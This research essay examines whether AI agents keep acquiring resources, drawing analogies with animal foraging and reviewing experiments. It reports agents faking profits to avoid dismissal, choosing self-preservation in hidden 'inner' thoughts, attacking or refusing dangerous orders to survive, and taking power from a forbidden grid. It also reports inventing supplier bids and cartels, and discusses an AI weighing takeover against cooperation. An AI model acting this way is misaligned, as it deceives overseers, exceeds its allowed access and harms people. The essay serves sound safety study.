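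Suppose the AI has goals its developers didn't intend, and that it sees a 50% chance of taking over the universe and a 51% chance that people would pay a promised wage. If the universe is worth at most 1 to the AI and failure of either plan is worth 0, rebellion is worth at most 0.5. A payment of $394 is worth about 0.98, and 51% of that is slightly more than 0.5, so the AI should cooperate. With future payments discounted at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. On the same terms, people would have to offer about 98% of the universe to an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount.

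The exact curve matters little. If the 0.01 were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would be about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which Thornley and MacAskill think could still be affordable for very capable AI. But at any value above about 0.07, the AI would be so cautious that it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than wait for a 51% chance of $394.

However, this ceiling doesn't determine when the AI stops acquiring. Thornley and MacAskill point out that such a utility function describes choices between gambles and implies nothing about how hard the AI will work for another dollar. They suggest training it to work as hard for a dollar when it has $1,000 as when it has $10, so that it stays useful. This AI corresponds to the agent in the worked example for which units are free, which turns down dangerous gains but keeps accepting safe ones.

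Thornley and MacAskill accept that it might be better to create AIs that don't care about resources at all. But, like Ngo and his co-authors, they expect training to reinforce some drive to acquire resources, and they propose shaping that drive. Their proposal would limit the risks an AI will take to get more, as hawks limit a great tit's feeding, but the AI would still want more.

Paying the AI also fails if it is more confident of winning than of being paid. Because the value of additional resources levels off for the AI, no offer can be large enough to make up the difference. One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that such AIs would never make a clumsy early attempt that could serve as a warning. The reply was that if an AI revealed its real goals in exchange for payment, this would provide the same warning without the damage.

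The curve also has no lower bound. An AI that followed it exactly would assign a debt of $2,000 a utility of about minus 485 million. It would turn down a near-certain fortune to avoid a one in 100 million chance of that debt. If it cared about human welfare in this way, it might refuse useful instructions that slightly raised the risk of a disaster. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximizing welfare, and think it fits better with following instructions within fixed rules.

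Early experiments show that training can instill some of this caution. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it hypothetical gambles with astronomically large prizes. It chose the safer, cooperative option in about 70% of cases, up from 2%, but it still took the big gamble too often to be a dependable safeguard.

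Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if they were always given that description. Two Gemma models adopted the character almost fully. Two Qwen models changed much less on the standard test, but they held up better than models trained by other methods when the researchers changed the test's format. All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly.

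### Having enough and being sure of it

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any outcome that is good enough. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Stuart Armstrong, 2011) describes one whose goal is an expected nine paperclips. It meets that goal once it is 90% sure of having made ten, whereas a maximizer that valued no more than ten would keep counting them to be certain. Armstrong argues that the satisficer is less safe than it looks. If it can alter itself, becoming a maximizer is an easy way to meet its goal, because a maximizer would almost certainly make at least nine paperclips, and the goal gives it no reason not to.

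One reply is that a satisficer's goal doesn't require it to become a maximizer. A plan to make ten paperclips and stop is also good enough, so a developer can't tell from the goal alone which plan the agent will choose. Another reply is that a real satisficer avoids unnecessary effort, and becoming a maximizer takes a lot of effort. On this view, cost is again what limits the agent.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for having ten paperclips and is 90% sure that it has them. Each recount cuts its remaining doubt to a tenth, so the first recount is worth 0.09 points, the second 0.009 and the third 0.0009. If a recount costs 0.005 points, the agent should stop after two. If recounting were free, it should never stop, and it would also have a reason to acquire anything that made the count more reliable.

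Diminishing returns from resources could lead an AI to finish its task and then use up the world's resources checking it, although another reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested they would prevent this. On Thornley and MacAskill's curve, an AI with $2,000 should pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing everything, although the expected loss is only 10 cents. Its second thousand dollars is worth almost nothing to it, so it readily gives the money up for a little more safety. An animal's fat is similar insurance, but the danger of carrying it keeps the reserve small.

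Thornley and MacAskill consider a related worry, that a cautious AI might seize control to prevent disasters. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that only a successful takeover could prevent. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success cuts the risk to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the risk stays at 20%, but the AI has a 51% chance of being paid, and it could use the money to soften the harm. That leaves a 9.8% chance of a catastrophe it cannot soften. Since the curve makes softening a disaster almost as valuable as preventing it, the AI should still cooperate.

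The argument works only if the payment arrives and is still useful during the catastrophe, and it again requires the AI to trust people more than it trusts its own chances. Armstrong's worry still applies to an AI that could take over with little risk.

### Two language models that lost their targets

In *BioBlue* (2025, revised 2026), Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models could respect limits of this kind. They used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran each task ten times per model, with 100 steps per run. At each step the model received the full history of its choices and rewards, then replied with an amount to consume or harvest.

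In the simplest task, the model had to keep one internal level near a target. The level drifted at random by −5 to +3 each step. The model could raise it by eating but could only wait for it to fall. Each unit eaten earned 1 point, but once the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the gap. Both models mostly did well on this task.

They had much more trouble with two independent levels. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets for 41 steps and then began overfeeding the second, which finished 227 units too high. In another run, it made nearly every meal 5 units larger than the last. At step 99 it ate 325 units when the level was already more than 10,000 above its target. By the task's formula, that step earned 325 points and lost about 110,000.

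A different task had diminishing returns. The model could harvest ten units a step, divided between two goals, and lost points if the totals were uneven. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first goal from step 11. By the last step, ten units earned about 0.9 points on that goal and would have earned about 6 on the neglected one. The penalty for imbalance was 460 points. A hint about balance in the instructions improved the results, but some runs still failed.

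Language models didn't always take too much in a task with a renewable crop. GPT-4o mini often harvested too little, while Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much and slowed the regrowth.

These failures show that a model can understand a limit, keep to it for dozens of steps and then ignore it even though doing so greatly lowers its score, but they don't show that it wanted more. The growing meals increased by five each time (20, 25, 30, 35), which looks like a model continuing a number pattern from its own history. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list this as one possible explanation, alongside a learned habit of maximizing and a gradual drift in the model's internal state during repetitive work, but their experiments can't distinguish between the three.

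The tests also don't show what training with such rewards would do, because the models only read the scores and weren't trained on them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose found the failures by reading the logs and didn't report how often they occurred, though some runs went well to the end.

### How newer models value larger amounts

Tests of 2026 models bear on the related question of whether large amounts lose value for them. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave models a choice between a sure amount, which varied, and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. An agent that values tokens in proportion to their number should switch to the sure option at about 10. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6, while GPT-5.6 switched at about 9.5, which was as close to 10 as the test could detect. Newer models seem to calculate the average payoff of each option and choose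 the larger, which Mikaelson and colleagues think also explains why models' answers have become more consistent. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, choosing more cautiously and less consistently.

Larger stakes made the leading models more cautious. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept about $8.5 million for certain in place of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million, and GPT-5.6 would accept about $9.2 million. An AI with Thornley and MacAskill's curve would accept $5,000,069. The three leading models therefore value money much more like the agent with steady returns than like the one with a ceiling.

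When the researchers told models that their tokens would determine how many extra processors they or another AI received, several became more cautious, but GPT-5.6 did not change.

The gambles were hypothetical, and a model can choose a sure payoff either because it is risk-averse or because additional resources are of little use to it. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict how a model behaves as an agent that must acquire the resources itself.

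## Does the agent itself pay the cost?

A great tit burns its own reserves as it feeds, and its brain receives signals about how much is left. A language model can lose points for each search during training and so learn to search less. After deployment, it keeps the habit but no longer loses points. The company or the user pays for the searches, and the model starts the next question in the same state whether it has just made one search or fifty.

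A habit like this can be good enough while conditions stay the same. Signals of its current state let an animal adjust its behavior, for example by eating more after a fast or taking more risks when it is close to starving.

### Habits and responses

An experimenter can test whether a model searches out of habit or responds to the penalty for each search by changing that penalty after training. In the earlier example, each search halved a model's chance of being wrong, so a model that earned 1 point for a right answer did best to make five searches at a penalty of 0.02 points each, or three at 0.1. Suppose a model trains only with the 0.02 penalty, and its instructions then state that the penalty is 0.1. A model with a fixed habit will still make five searches, while one that weighs the penalty will make three. The experimenter can also change the value of a right answer. If it falls to a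 quarter of a point and the penalty is still 0.02, the model that weighs the penalty should again stop at three.

Psychologists have long used this kind of test on rats. In an experiment C. D. Adams reported in 1982, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Adams then put some of them off the pellets by pairing the pellets with a drug that causes nausea, and gave them the lever again with no pellets. Those that had earned 100 pellets in training pressed less than rats that still liked the pellets, while those that had earned 500 pressed about as much. Long training under one fixed cost penalty might make a model's sparing use of resources similarly rigid, though models and rats learn in different ways.

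The closest test on language models comes from Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*. Five small models took part in a simulation of 30 days. Each day they could earn 200, 500 or 800 units of energy by answering an easy, medium or hard question. Every token they wrote used energy, at a price their instructions stated, and an agent with no energy left shut down unless another agent donated some. In one set of runs the price rose with the size of the model, and in another every model paid the same low price. Dividing the energy each agent used by its price gives roughly the number of tokens it wrote. These are the figures for runs in which each agent's goal was to maximize its own energy:

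| Model | Higher price, as a multiple of the lower | Tokens per day at the lower price | Tokens per day at the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 2 | 4,370 | 4,230 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2 | 3,660 | 3,470 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2 | 4,730 | 4,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.8 | 7,650 | 7,780 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3 | 10,220 | 10,020 |

The agents wrote almost exactly as much when each token cost two or three times as much, and they chose hard questions equally often, in 38% of attempts. All five agents lasted the full 30 days at the lower price. At the higher price, the two largest models lasted 14 and 5 days on average, although they sat out 10% to 14% of days, which they never did at the lower price.

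These models were not trained with a penalty on tokens. Lamb and colleagues trained agents on many budgets, and those agents learned to plan around the number of steps they had left, which the untrained model had largely ignored. A live signal therefore seems to restrain a model only after training has taught it to respond, and training with one fixed penalty may not teach that. Larger and newer models may respond better without special training.

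### Why paying gives an agent a reason to acquire

Some developers want agents to pay their own costs. *The Agent Economy* (2026) observes that agents without money of their own depend on human sponsors, and proposes that agents use their earnings to rent computers and buy model access. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), software charges the agent's account on every cycle, whatever the agent does, and halts the agent if the balance falls below a floor. The paper compares this charge to metabolism.

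*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives the condition for an agent to support itself:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(fees) + C(retries).

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, and the right side is its total spending on running its model, using tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed attempts. An agent with $500 and costs of $20 a day lasts 25 days if it earns nothing. To last longer, it must earn money whatever its job is, much as a hungry animal must find food.

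An agent that must cover its running costs may need to do more than break even, because income varies and a reserve protects it through a bad week. Money, unlike fat, is not dangerous to carry, so running costs alone would give the agent a reason to save but no reason to stop saving. An agent that is nearly broke also has more reason to gamble or cheat, just as a hungry vole should accept more danger than a well-fed one.

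Today's agents would often have little money left if they had to pay for their own computation. According to AI Engineer (2026), a store run by Claude took in $17,194 between early March and late June 2026, while its tokens cost $15,744. If the store had paid for those tokens, it would have had about 8 cents of every dollar left for stock and rent.

A designer therefore faces a dilemma, because an agent may be thrifty only out of habit if using resources doesn't deplete its own supply, but making it depend on such a supply gives it a need for resources.

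### Agents that could run out of energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models on a 30-by-30 grid based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for sugar. Staying still used 1 unit of energy a step and moving used 2. Finding food gave an agent 50 units, and an agent that ran out of energy died. The instructions set no goal but explained that agents could share energy or kill others to take it.

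In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, GPT-4.1 never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83%. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attacks fell to 17%. They take this as a sign that the original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. A simpler reading is that the sentence changed the role the model was playing, since it changed nothing about the energy. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, after rounding, which suggests six trials per condition. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as that between 83% and 17% about one time in twelve.

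Some agents were also less obedient when obeying could kill them. GPT-4o agents sent to fetch a treasure complied in every trial when the path was safe, but in only a third when it crossed deadly poison. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 always complied. In a larger population with rich patches of food, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy, much as a full animal might. GPT-4o agents kept roaming, although moving used twice as much energy as staying put.

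Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, separated the wording of the instructions from the real consequences. Six agents shared a world for up to 25 days. Each started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day plus 0.08 for every call to its model. Agents could earn energy by solving three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. In the twelve worlds of the main experiment, agents made about 23 calls a day, so each used nearly 5 units a day, enough to exhaust its starting energy in less than eight days. The puzzles they solved replaced only about a quarter of what they used.

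In four further worlds, Zhang and Shang deleted the sentence that told agents to survive but kept the costs. All the agents still died, and they rescued one another about as often as before by passing energy to an agent about to run out. In another four worlds, agents still had an energy balance, but running out had no effect. Transfers of energy fell to 1, from 41 in the matched worlds, and rescues fell from 12 to none, so this behaviour depended on the consequence of running out rather than on the instruction to survive.

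Agents kept competing for the puzzles even when energy was useless, much like the agent that kept collecting keys it could not use. In those four worlds, agents contested 89 elections for the job of deciding who got which puzzle, and made 36 promises of puzzles to other agents. They had more time to compete, since they all reached day 25, while agents in the main experiment lived 11 days on average.

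In *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), four copies of the same model had to survive 13 turns, each using 1 unit of power a turn. They could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a forbidden grid, which the instructions described as supplying hospitals and homes. In the richest setting, every agent started with enough power for the whole game. Copies of Qwen 2.5 72B still tapped the grid about 20 times a game, collecting nearly 200 units when the group needed only 52. When power was scarce, they tapped it about 31 times. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never did in any setting. Scarcity significantly changed the behaviour of five of the eleven models, so need can increase taking, but the models that took the most did so even when they already had enough.

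### Agents that could run out of money

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a language model runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices. The run ends early if the model cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row.

Backlund and Petersson changed the daily fee for one model, GPT-4o mini, with five runs at each level. At $5 a day, every run ended within 100 days. With no fee, the model sold no more than with the original fee, and it often got stuck waiting for the next day. They suggest that it lacked the pressure of a recurring cost. The runs varied a great deal, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a running cost, like hunger, gets an agent to work. In these runs, the agent without a fee did too little, which is not what people who worry about acquisitive AI expect.

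The agents often misjudged their own position. One run of Gemini 1.5 Pro described itself as down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its shortest run, wrongly believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales. It declared the business closed and then reported the $2 fee to the FBI. Both agents had a tool for checking their balance, but they had to choose to use it, whereas a mouse's gut sends signals to its brain automatically.

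Later versions of the test are weaker evidence of need. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the second version keeps the $500 and the $2 fee but lasts a simulated year. The fees come to $730, so an agent needs about $230 of profit to cover them. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182 and invented bids from suppliers along the way. The test's goal of finishing with as much money as possible can explain a balance that large, but fear of bankruptcy cannot. Instructions often combine the two motives. In *Project Vend*, which used a real shop, Anthropic told Claude to generate profits and also that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

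Training matters too, since models that faced much the same costs on the Vending-Bench test behaved very differently. Andon Labs, which built the test, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier models and largely gave up their deception and power-seeking, though it still joined some price cartels. The next model the company describes, in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, went back to the old tactics and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies.

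An agent can also have a stake in someone else's money. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, had four models act as a company's financial manager and warned them that they would be dismissed after consecutive losses. All four reported the results accurately in two profitable years. In the three loss-making years that followed, they reported false profits in 40% to 80% of runs, except for GLM-4.5, which reported honestly in the first of those years. These figures do not show that the threat caused the lying, because a model might fake a profit simply to please the board, and it has no losses to hide in a good year.

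Lu and colleagues also wrote 1,000 scenarios in which an AI system could save itself by doing harm. They asked each model for a "superficial" thought to show users and an "inner" thought to keep hidden, with a choice in each. GPT-5 Chat chose to save itself in 0.9% of its superficial thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones. Asking a model for a secret thought encourages it to write a character with something to hide, so the 92.7% probably reflects role-play more than what the model would do.

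### Budgets that the agent cannot refill

Using up a budget as it runs gives an agent a reason to acquire things only if those things can replenish the budget. This condition may fail for honeybees, because a worker may have a lifetime limit on flying that no amount of nectar would extend.

A designer can do something similar by giving an agent a fixed number of steps or tokens for a task and showing it how many remain. This signal changes as the agent works, but nothing the agent earns adds to the number remaining. The best evidence that such a signal can work again comes from Lamb and colleagues, but they did not test whether their agents would have acquired more steps if they could.

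Some models kept drawing power from a forbidden grid when they already had plenty, which suggests that some agents would break a limit if they could. The limit therefore has to be in software that the agent cannot change. Even then, an agent could ask its user for a bigger budget or get another agent to do some of the work. In Hansen and colleagues' competitive runs, some agents asked their rivals for donations.

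A fixed budget can also stop an agent without making it use resources sparingly. Zhang and Shang ran one world without puzzles, where agents had energy and a separate quota of model calls. All six agents used up their calls and shut down with energy left.

Whether an agent saves steps may depend on what happens to the ones it doesn't use. If they expire at the end of each task, it gains nothing by saving them. If they carry over, it can use them on harder tasks. For example, if each task comes with 100 steps, and most tasks need 60 but an occasional one needs 150, two ordinary tasks leave 80 spare steps, more than the extra 50 a hard one needs. But carrying steps over makes the budget partly refillable, like an animal's fat reserves, and the agent could build up its reserve faster by skipping checks on the ordinary tasks.

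Another option is a signal that rises when an agent takes too much, rather than when it runs short. Mohammadi and Yavari tested a version of this on two of their greediest models. A "cortisol" score rose each time an agent tapped the forbidden grid, and above a threshold the agent received a message describing strong guilt. A second score rewarded cooperation in the same way. For comparison, they gave other agents the same moral and emotional guidance in their instructions from the start. The table gives the share of turns on which agents tapped the grid.

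| Model and power supply | No guidance | Guidance in the instructions | Signal after the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, scarce | 69% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, ample | 47% | 5% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, scarce | 60% | 40% | 13% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, ample | 37% | 3% | 7% |

The signal worked much better than written guidance only for Qwen when power was scarce, though Mohammadi and Yavari present this as a general conclusion. When power was ample, written guidance worked slightly better for both models. Some agents with written guidance planned to tap the grid first and make amends later, which is harder to plan when the signal comes without warning. The signal cost the agents nothing, however. They read a sentence about guilt and may have acted as a guilty character would.
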